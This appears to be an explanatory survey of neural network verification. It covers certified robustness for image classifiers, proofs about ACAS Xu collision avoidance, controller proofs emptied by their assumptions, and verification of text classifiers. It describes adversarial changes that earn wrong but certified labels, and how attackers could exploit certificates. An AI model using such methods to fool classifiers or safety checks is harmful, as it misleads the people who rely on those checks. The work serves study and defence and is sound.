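On CIFAR-10 the wrong answers had the larger average radius at every noise level. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the two averages were about equal at the lowest level, and the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the other two. The paper's statement that altered images get larger radii is therefore too broad. But the researchers tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

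Altered images are not easy to screen out by radius, even though their average radius is smaller. At the highest ImageNet noise level, unaltered images had a mean radius of 1.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and altered images had a mean of 0.64 with a standard deviation of about 0.3. A cut-off high enough to reject most of the altered images would also reject many of the unaltered ones.

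The other defence was CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training with limits on each pixel. At ε = 8/255, nine small networks gave correct, certified answers for an average of 27.9% of unaltered images and wrong, certified answers for 33.1% of altered ones. For eight larger networks, the figures were 28.8% and 32.7%. An operator who trusted every certified answer would have accepted wrong labels for altered images more often than correct labels for unaltered ones. At 2/255, the paper's table implies that 46% to 50% of altered images got wrong, certified answers, but its text gives roughly 15%.

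Ghiasi and colleagues point out that the certificates remain technically correct. Each one guarantees that no image within a small distance gets a different label, and their changes were larger than that distance. To support their claim that the altered pictures look natural, they give examples, including a black swan that the classifier labelled as a hook. The certified radii are more certain than the number of altered pictures that would look natural to an attentive viewer.

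### When the right answer changes inside the set

A larger ε would bring more of these changes inside the perturbation set, but it can also bring in images of something else.

If two images of different classes lie at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them belongs to both perturbation sets, so no network can be correct and robust on both. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, a uniform mid-grey image is within ε of every image, so no network could be correct and robust on both a three and an eight.

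Published work on handwritten digits has come close to that limit. With ε = 0.4, a white stroke on a black background can fade to 0.6 while a new stroke appears at 0.4, so a three can gain the missing parts of an eight in almost the same grey as its own strokes. If the network is robust around that three at this ε, it must still classify the altered image as a three.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether people would read such images differently. A program altered 100 test digits by moving each one towards a similar-looking digit of another class. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the people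 agreed on a new one.

| Largest change per pixel | Altered by | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Careless labelling does not explain the disagreement, since all the participants agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

The researchers then tested a network with a proved accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly as the proof would suggest. It matched the labels people gave after the changes on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction has 60%) and on 12% of the images altered by hand.

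The 87% and the 12% come from different samples, and a person chose the changes behind the 12% to produce errors. This is still a fair test, because a robustness claim must hold for the worst change in the set it covers. The proof was mathematically correct, but its specification required the original label across the whole set, and that label had become wrong for many of these images.

Training for robustness made this problem worse. On images that the program had changed by up to 0.3 and people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting the training images helped, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

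Changes of the sizes that verifiers now handle are less likely to alter the correct label of a colour photograph. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. The 2026 certificates stop at 8/255, so label changes probably inflate the 35.49% very little. For those networks, changes outside the certified region are the bigger worry.

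No choice of ε removes both problems, because the distance between two pictures is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, random noise leaves a photograph of a goldfinch looking the same, while a different change of equal Euclidean size replaces the bird with a pineapple. A network should still classify the picture as a goldfinch after the first change, but not after the second.

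Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so copying the label of the nearest labelled image would classify a new image perfectly.

### Whether distance-based certificates are worth having

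Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attackers who have to keep their changes too small to see, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original it has to resemble. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker who does want to be discreet could shift a picture by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, though for most images it is a large change by any of the usual distance measures.

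They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker leaves the image unchanged and hopes the network misclassifies it. This would work 42.81% of the time against the normal CIFAR-10 network trained for 8/255. A defence that raises ordinary error makes this attack more likely to succeed.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often attackers turn up. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. The same calculation is possible for the two normal CIFAR-10 networks of 2026. Suppose that attackers who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 supply a share p of the images, that all errors cost the same, and that the network trained for 2/255 fails on every attacked image. Its accuracy in per cent is then

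83.54(1 − p),

while the network trained for 8/255 gets at most

57.19(1 − p) + 36.83p.

The second network does better only when p is above 41.7%. If the first network withstands some of the attacks, the threshold is higher. Few systems face attacks that often. However, an error chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary one, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in the same paper with part of the argument. He argued that test sets in academic benchmarks don't necessarily resemble the conditions of use, and that for security it also matters whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and reuse it against other networks. An error that is very rare among random inputs can still be easy to produce on purpose. Goodfellow also defended studying small changes as basic research that might later be relevant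 to security.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend distance limits partly as a building block. The rotations of an image don't form a ball around it, but a verifier can limit the angle instead of the pixels, as Duong and colleagues did with the strength of a blur. Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can write down "looks the same to a person" in a form a verifier could use. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues' proof supports this argument, but it leads them to doubt that robustness within a distance can ever lead to robustness in general, while Mangal and colleagues keep distance because a verifier can work with it.

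Their main formal result concerns what certified accuracy is worth under attack:

certified accuracy on unaltered images ≤ accuracy under any attack limited to ε.

The result assumes that the attacker stays within ε, that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays the same within ε of each image. Mangal and colleagues call the last two assumptions mild. The digit experiment shows that the third can fail even when the second holds. If the network correctly classifies two images of different classes and certifies both at 0.4, they must be more than 0.8 apart, because otherwise the network would have to give their midpoint two labels. People still saw other digits inside the certified regions.

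They also prove that if a system answers only when it can certify the input at ε, then no answer it gives is the result of an attack. The proof assumes that the attacker stays within ε of the original image, so the original lies inside the certified set and must share the answer. Ghiasi and colleagues dropped this assumption, so the certificates their altered images received do not contradict the proof.

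Cullen and colleagues, writing in 2025, see that assumption as the main reason for concern. They warn that current certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security", because an operator who believes in the guarantee may not bother with other protection. An attacker who can read a certificate can even use it to skip searching where the answer cannot change, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see certificates. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal, but Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can deliberately make the check fail and so make the system less useful.

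More recent defenders concede some of this. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) accept that a certificate does not make an answer correct, and they think no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) makes the bolder claim that Euclidean distance already covers many threats that matter for security, including stickers on traffic signs. Euclidean distance can describe these changes, but the certified radii are far too small to include them. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. Every average radius that Ghiasi and colleagues measured was below that. Mangal and colleagues track progress at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.14. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image,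 that radius lets each value change by about two thirds of one brightness step.

Computing a certificate can also take a long time. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), exact verification is typically limited to smaller models of known design, while smoothing works with any model but has to run it many times per image. For the six certified networks of 2026, the 2,994 undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing. Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is mainly useful as part of training, because the developer can then shape the network to suit a fast method.

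The objections matter much less when something outside the network limits how much the image can change. For example, if an image format rounds every pixel value by at most one step, and the certificate covers changes of that size, the rounding can't alter the classifier's answer. But a person with a camera, a sticker or an image editor can change the image by more than that.

### From test images to all inputs

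All the certified accuracies above come from proofs about one test image at a time. A figure for new images adds a statistical step. For n test images drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured share is off by t or more:

probability ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

With n = 10,000, the chance of an error of 1.36 percentage points or more is at most 5%. The normal network's certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore very likely between 34.1% and 36.9% on new images of the same kind. That range may not hold for other kinds of images, since the sign classifier did worse on Belgian and Chinese signs.

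A proof of local robustness can't cover every possible image unless the network always gives the same answer. A picture of a cat can be changed into a picture of a dog through a series of steps smaller than ε. If the network classifies both correctly, its answer must change between two neighbouring pictures in the series, and it isn't robust at either of them.

Global robustness gets around this by letting the network abstain. As Cullen and colleagues define it, the requirement is

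for all x₁, x₂ with distance(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε: the answers agree, or the network abstains on at least one of the two.

This leaves a band between the classes in which the network gives no answer. Brau and colleagues explain how to get there with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the scores can change anywhere. If an input moves by a Euclidean distance d, the whole list of scores moves by at most L·d, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L·d. The answer therefore can't change within

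margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is that of the class the network chose. Running the network once gives the margin, so a certificate for a new image costs almost nothing extra. A network that abstains whenever this radius is below ε is globally robust, because two inputs that both pass the check and lie within ε of each other must share an answer.

A good value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid one, but the errors also multiply. If each of ten layers has a limit 20% too high, the product is about six times too high and the certified radius about six times too small. Developers therefore build and train networks to have a small known L and large margins. According to Cullen and colleagues, such certificates can be ten times faster to compute than those from smoothing, but are often smaller.

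Global robustness still guarantees only stability, so even a network that always abstains satisfies it. It also doesn't stop an attacker from moving an image across the abstention band and well into another class, as Ghiasi and colleagues' changes do.

Proving that a network's answers are *right* on all inputs requires a rule that defines the right answer for each one. Nobody has such a rule for photographs, and most combinations of 3,072 colour values look like static. Control problems can be easier. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of nine control tasks in which the verifier has to prove safety properties over the entire bounded range of states. Each task has only two to six state variables and defines which states are safe, so nobody has to label the inputs one by one.

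## Aircraft collision avoidance: ten proved properties and the whole system

Aircraft collision avoidance is also a control problem, in which seven numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft. ACAS Xu, the best-known test problem in neural network verification, comes from work on collision avoidance.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises the drone whether to turn. Its developers worked mainly with a lookup table that gives the best advisory for each situation. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues describe these networks as an early prototype. Researchers later found failures in the networks, but those failures are not evidence that the table, or any system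 in service, has the same faults.

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five other numbers as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The prototype chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

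Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| 2 | The same | "Clear" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | Proved |
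| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Not "clear" | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Refuted |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
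| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |

Reluplex fully proved six of the ten properties. Over all 171 checks, it produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and timed out on the other 5. The annual verification competition uses the same properties but, as Ladner and colleagues report, checks the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 checks.

Katz and colleagues reconsidered property 2 after finding 35 counterexamples to it. The networks tend to repeat their last advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided this was acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. They planned to retrain that network.

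Some of the formal properties are much narrower than their descriptions. Property 6 is described as covering any intruder that is "sufficiently far away". The formal version requires the intruder to be at least 12,000 feet away, but also at least 40 degrees from straight ahead and flying within 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the drone's. The proof does not cover an equally distant intruder whose heading differs by one more degree.

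### One advisory and a whole encounter

The system gives a new advisory every second. If s is the situation, a the advisory, N the set of networks and f the motion of the two aircraft over one second, an encounter unfolds as

aₜ = N(sₜ, aₜ₋₁), sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

Each advisory changes the next situation, and it also determines which network runs next. To be safe, the system must keep the aircraft apart at every step of every encounter. The ten properties have a simpler form:

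for all s in some region R: N(s, a) is an acceptable advisory.

The motion f does not appear in this statement, so the statement alone can't establish that the aircraft stay apart. A system that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy properties 3 and 4, since it would never output "clear of conflict". But the drone would stay within 3 degrees of its original course and could hit the intruder.

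Property 5 covers only situations that are already near mid-air collisions, which for two aircraft at the same altitude means being within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The property applies to intruders between 250 and 400 feet away, and its one network handles aircraft at the same altitude.

Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. The two aircraft fly almost directly towards each other, the drone at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

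Property 9 leaves more time. The intruder is at least 2,000 feet away and neither aircraft flies faster than 150 feet per second, so the drone has at least five seconds before the two aircraft come within 500 feet. The proof guarantees a strong left turn at the start, but it doesn't cover the advisories that follow.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together, working backwards from collisions.

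1. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude throughout.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate, a second of flight is a linear calculation that a computer can reverse exactly.
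3. They ran the networks on these earlier situations and kept only those in which the networks would give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. They repeated the second and third steps, going back one second at a time.

The search of a group ends when no earlier situation is left, which means nothing leads to those collisions, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart. The system is not yet active at that distance, so the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

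The third step has to cover infinitely many situations. Bak and Tran made the number finite by rounding the network's inputs, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. A proof from this method therefore applies to a stand-in system that rounds its inputs. They prove that the method is sound for the rounded system and state that the original may still be unsafe.

They could check for collisions directly. Whenever the search found a collision, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If no collision occurred in the replay, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

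They also assumed favourable conditions: the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once. These assumptions weaken a proof of safety, because real intruders turn and real sensors have errors, but they make a collision stronger evidence against the system, because it fails even when nothing else goes wrong.

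### The collisions

The search found its first collisions within about a minute, and the original networks collided too.

In one encounter, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way, and the aircraft end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though it would probably mean retraining the networks.

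In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder came from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the drone, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving away from its path. Judging by the positions and speeds in the published trace, the two would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the system advised a right turn that took the drone back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other.

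Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, as long as it prevents more.

Bak and Tran consider a jump in the angle input a likely cause of a third collision. An intruder directly behind the drone is at both +180 and −180 degrees, so a tiny movement across that line sends the input from one end of its range to the other. When this happened, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, shortly before the collision.

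Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, under the same favourable assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitudes started different and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulated collisions at constant altitude involved slow drones and fast intruders, according to the paper's figures (one sentence in its text reverses this). The fastest drone among them flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 882.

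The researchers then looked for conditions under which they could prove the system safe. For drones flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. Those speeds are close to the speed of sound and far faster than most drones fly. For drones flying between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found a marginal collision in the original system, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart.

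The successful proof applies to the rounded system and checks the distance only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 500-foot zone without being inside it at any check. The analysis would probably detect many such encounters anyway, because it also includes nearly identical ones that start a fraction of a second earlier or later. But the proof doesn't guarantee this, and Bak and Tran note that covering the time between checks would require extending the method.

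Fixing the speeds makes a proof easier still. Earlier researchers had used 227 hours of processor time to prove a similar but simpler system safe for a drone flying at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute. The same networks cause collisions at other speeds, but someone who knew only the fixed-speed result could easily think the system was safe.

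### Assumptions that make a proof empty

Every proof about an encounter needs assumptions about the surroundings. If an obstacle can appear directly in front of a moving car, for instance, no controller can be safe. But an assumption that seems reasonable can exclude from the proof the situations in which the controller fails.

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how this happens with a self-driving car that must stop for stationary obstacles. Their example involves no neural network. The car is at position x with speed v, and the obstacle is at position c. In each round of the model, the surroundings choose c, the controller decides whether to accept a requested acceleration or brake hard, and the car moves for up to one second. The surroundings may choose any obstacle position that leaves the car room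 to stop:

c − x ≥ v²/(2 × 3),

where 3 is the car's assumed braking rate. The faulty controller accepts an acceleration whenever the car could not reach the obstacle within the next second, even at its maximum acceleration of 2:

c − x ≥ v + 2/2.

Suppose the car is stationary at 0 and the obstacle is at 1. The controller's condition holds, since 1 ≥ 0 + 1, so the controller accepts a requested acceleration of 1.8. One second later the car is at 0.9 with a speed of 1.8. It needs a distance of 1.8²/6 = 0.54 to stop but has only 0.1 left, so a real car would crash.

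In the next round, the model's environment sets the obstacle's position again. The rule requires at least 0.54 of free road, so the obstacle has to move from 1 to at least 1.44. This happens every time the controller makes the mistake, so the car never passes the obstacle. Selvaraj and colleagues' proof that this controller is "safe" contains no error. They used KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about systems that combine software and motion.

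The fault lies in how the assumption interacts with the controller. To expose it, the researchers add a condition on the loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start and stays true after every round. The original proof used "the car has not passed the obstacle". The new condition requires that whenever the invariant holds, the obstacle must be allowed to stay where it is. This calls for a stronger invariant, such as "the car can still stop in time", and the faulty controller does not preserve it. A correct controller also allows for the braking distance after the next second:

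c − x ≥ v + 2/2 + (v + 2)²/(2 × 3).

In the example, the right-hand side is about 1.67, which is more than 1, so this controller brakes. Its proof succeeds with the stronger invariant.

In the researchers' second example, the model includes the assumption that the requested acceleration would never carry the car further than its braking distance. The car is then safe whatever the safety controller does, so a proof of safety provides no evidence about that controller. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and rule out every possible behaviour, which makes any safety statement true.

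A common check is to prove that the model allows at least one safe run. This catches the contradiction, but not the idle controller. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest removing the controller and trying the proof again. If it still succeeds, the original proof did not test the controller.

Bak and Tran's model avoids both faults. Their intruder flies straight whatever the drone does, so it cannot move out of the drone's way. The model also includes intruders on a direct collision course, so a system that never advised a turn would fail. These assumptions are restrictive, but a reader can see what they exclude. The moving obstacle is harder to see because it appears only when the controller and the assumption are combined.

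### What aviation authorities want to know

Companies need approval from certification authorities before they can use machine learning in safety-critical aircraft functions. In a benchmark description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, says this calls for high-assurance design and verification methods. It considers checking a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions. The company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report on the subject in April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA).

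The three networks in the company's benchmark use a series of sensor measurements to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of the benchmark's properties require the estimate to remain stable when 2 to 16 of the measurements change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a measurement rises or falls, or to stay within a certain range for certain inputs.

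All of these concern a single estimate, which makes more sense for predicting a bearing's remaining life than for collision avoidance. A bearing-life estimate doesn't change the next sensor reading within seconds, whereas an advisory to turn changes what the collision-avoidance system measures next. A certification argument for ACAS Xu would need proofs about both the networks and the encounters they produce.

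### Covering every state

Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs to one ACAS Xu network, but it concerns only one advisory. The competition's cersyve benchmark, the set of nine control tasks mentioned earlier, goes further by including the system's motion.

For each task, a network marks some states as safe. The verifier then has to prove two things over the whole bounded range of states:

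- every marked state satisfies the safety constraint;
- from every marked state, the controller leads to another marked state.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe at every later step. The second condition serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in the car example. The designers built the controller, the constraint and the equations of motion into the network, as in the power-grid benchmark.

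These proofs can also be trivial, because a network that marks no states satisfies both conditions. Someone therefore has to check that the marked region includes the states in which the system will operate. The equations of motion also have to be right. In a related benchmark on the stability of a small aircraft with four rotors, the designers replaced the equations with a neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies only to the approximation.

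### Proofs relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The obvious objection is that the model is the weak point. Selvaraj and colleagues had to model only a car's position, its speed and one obstacle, and a plausible model still allowed a proof that a dangerous controller was safe. A model that included people and institutions would be far harder to get right.

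One reply is that the model can allow many possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof holds as long as the real behaviour is among them, just as a relaxation can safely include outputs that a network never produces. A monitor can also watch for events that the model rules out and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller. This is a good answer where engineers can bound what might happen, as they can with a car's braking distance. It is less convincing for open-ended settings, because a model broad enough to include everything people might do may also include situations that no system could handle safely. The cersyve proofs have the proposed structure, but in 2026 their networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

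## Text classifiers and language models: regions of vectors in place of sentences

People can ask the same thing in countless ways, which makes conversation hard to specify. A chatbot may have to disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks, as recent EU legislation requires. They might ask "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", and a proof that the system recognises the question should also cover wordings that nobody has written down yet.

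Distance is little help in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. "I am now a doctor" and "I am not a doctor" differ by one letter and contradict each other, while the two questions about robots have only the word "a" in common.

Neural networks work on numbers, so a language system begins with an embedding, a function that turns each sentence into a vector, or list of numbers. Verifiers can work with the distances between vectors. Developers train embeddings to place sentences with similar meanings close together, but nothing guarantees this. Most vectors also don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap.

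### The safeNLP benchmark

The same group contributed safeNLP, a text benchmark, to the annual verification competition. It has two collections of sentences. In one, a classifier has to pick out questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and in the other it has to pick out medical queries. These are the "positive" sentences, which a chatbot should handle with special care. Ladner and colleagues describe how the designers turn each one into a specification:

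1. A program alters the sentence, for example by adding typos or dropping words, and a chatbot called Vicuna rephrases it.
2. Sentence-BERT, a language model that produces embeddings, turns the results into points in a 30-dimensional space.
3. The designers draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier answers "positive" everywhere in the box.

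If aⱼ and bⱼ are the smallest and largest values of coordinate j among the points, the specification is

for all x with aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ in all 30 coordinates: the classifier answers "positive".

The classifier has one layer of 128 ReLUs and two output scores, for a total of 4,226 parameters. The version of Sentence-BERT in Casadio and colleagues' study has 22 million. The proof starts from Sentence-BERT's output, so it covers only the classifier, which has about 0.02% of the system's parameters.

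The proof still guarantees the right answer for any positive sentence whose vector lies in the box. Running Sentence-BERT on a sentence shows whether its vector lies there, but one could then also run the tiny classifier and see its answer. The proof therefore adds something only for sentences that nobody has tried, and there is no practical way to list which of those have vectors in the box.

Suppose three versions of a question have the vectors (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second. A fourth version at (0.35, 0.6) lies just outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. The corner (0.3, 0.8) is in the box even if no sentence has that vector, and a mistake there would make the proof fail without affecting any real sentence. If a sentence with a different meaning has the vector (0.2, 0.6),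 the proof guarantees a wrong answer for it.

A new wording is more likely to fall outside the box when there are more dimensions. If each coordinate independently had a 95% chance of staying within its range, the chance of all 30 doing so would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

### How many sentences the boxes contain

Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating thousands of altered sentences and counting how many fell inside at least one box. They compared boxes of a fixed size around each sentence with boxes drawn around altered versions of it. The proved shares below come from running a verifier called ERAN on a network with no special training.

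| Sentences | Box | Boxes proved | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Around word-level changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | ±0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | ±0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest boxes give the best verification results but are almost useless. For medical queries, the verifier proved the classifier robust in nearly all of them, yet they contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences.

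Boxes drawn around altered sentences do better on both measures than fixed boxes of ±0.05. However, the last column counts every box, proved or not. The study describes the 47.67% as the share inside verified boxes, but ERAN had proved only 1.80% of those boxes. Even with special training and a more precise verifier, the proved share reached only 45.12%, so 47.67% is an upper limit on the share of altered sentences that the proofs cover.

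The proved share depends heavily on the verifier. For one network and one set of medical boxes, the share ranged from 29.10% to 88.41% across four verifiers, though the boxes contained the same sentences each time.

In a later experiment, the researchers counted only sentences inside proved boxes. For their best network, these made up 70.6% of altered medical queries and 21.65% of altered robot questions. These figures are probably weak evidence about new wordings, because the test sentences may be the ones used to build the boxes. The study describes both sets in the same terms, and a box always contains the sentences it was built from. If the sets are the same, the share of sentences inside proved boxes should roughly equal the share of boxes proved. The results fit this: the verifier proved 73.47% of the medical boxes and 21.89% of the robot boxes, and the two shares differ by no more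 than about three percentage points for any network in the study.

### Sentences that don't belong in the box

Few proved boxes contained sentences with the wrong meaning. The researchers altered sentences that were not about the chatbot's identity and checked 40,270 of the results. In the worst case, three proved boxes contained 101 of these sentences, including "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?". The study reports this as 0.09% of all 3,400 boxes, but three is about 0.4% of the roughly 744 boxes the verifier had proved for that network. For medical queries, none of 12,709 sentences fell inside a proved box. These figures are lower limits because untested sentences could also fall inside proved boxes.

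How much this matters depends on what the classifier is used for. If it sends medical queries to a more cautious system, a harmless sentence in the box causes only inconvenience. If the box is supposed to contain only safe messages, a dangerous message inside it would get through and be certified as safe.

The altered sentences that define the boxes can also be wrong. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of sentences from the robot collection. One considered the original label wrong for 20% of them and the other for 24%, and they often disagreed about which ones. In one case, Vicuna turned a question about whether the chatbot was human into a question about whether it enjoyed conversation. Other rephrasings keep the meaning but are unlike anything a patient would write, such as "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" for "Hair loss!"

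All the safeNLP specifications require the answer "positive", so a classifier that always gives this answer would pass every one. Training for verification can make a real network answer "positive" more often. With a larger embedding model of 2.7 billion parameters, training on the boxes raised the proved share of boxes from 0.35% to 11.63% and the share of robot questions that the classifier caught from 87.29% to 99.80%. But the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 96.74% to 60.18%, on a collection where half the sentences are positive.

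### Lists of permitted changes

An older approach starts from words. Casadio and colleagues describe how, in 2019, Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to withstand word substitutions and used interval bounds to cover them. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the perturbation set contains every combination. If each of 20 words has eight replacements, the sentence has 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion, versions.

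The verifier draws a small box around the vectors of each word and its replacements, then passes all the boxes through the network together, so it doesn't have to try the sentences one by one. Unlike a safeNLP box, these boxes contain every sentence in the perturbation set by construction. They also include vectors that belong to no word, so the result can understate robustness.

The proof doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list, or rewordings that add, remove or reorder words. Substitution can turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a machine?" but not into "Am I speaking with a person?" The list may also allow sentences with a different meaning, because replacements that preserve the meaning individually can change it in combination.

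Typos require a different set of inputs. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) certifies classifiers against a limited number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one character. With 27 possible characters, a text of 100 characters has at most 5,427 versions one edit away, and a program can check them all. Two edits allow up to about 30 million versions. The paper's method avoids checking every version by bounding how much an edit can change the classifier's scores.

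Shorter texts were harder to certify. In one of the paper's two collections, certified texts averaged 258.9 characters and uncertified texts 228.0. The paper's explanation is that one character is likely to matter less to the meaning of a longer text. In a short text, the right answer may change within the set, for example when "now" becomes "not".

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore uses two lists for each text, one of edits that should keep the meaning and one of edits that should change it. If R₁ is the furthest that any edit on the first list moves the text's vector, and R₂ is the shortest distance that any edit on the second list moves it, the paper measures the gap

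R₂² − R₁².

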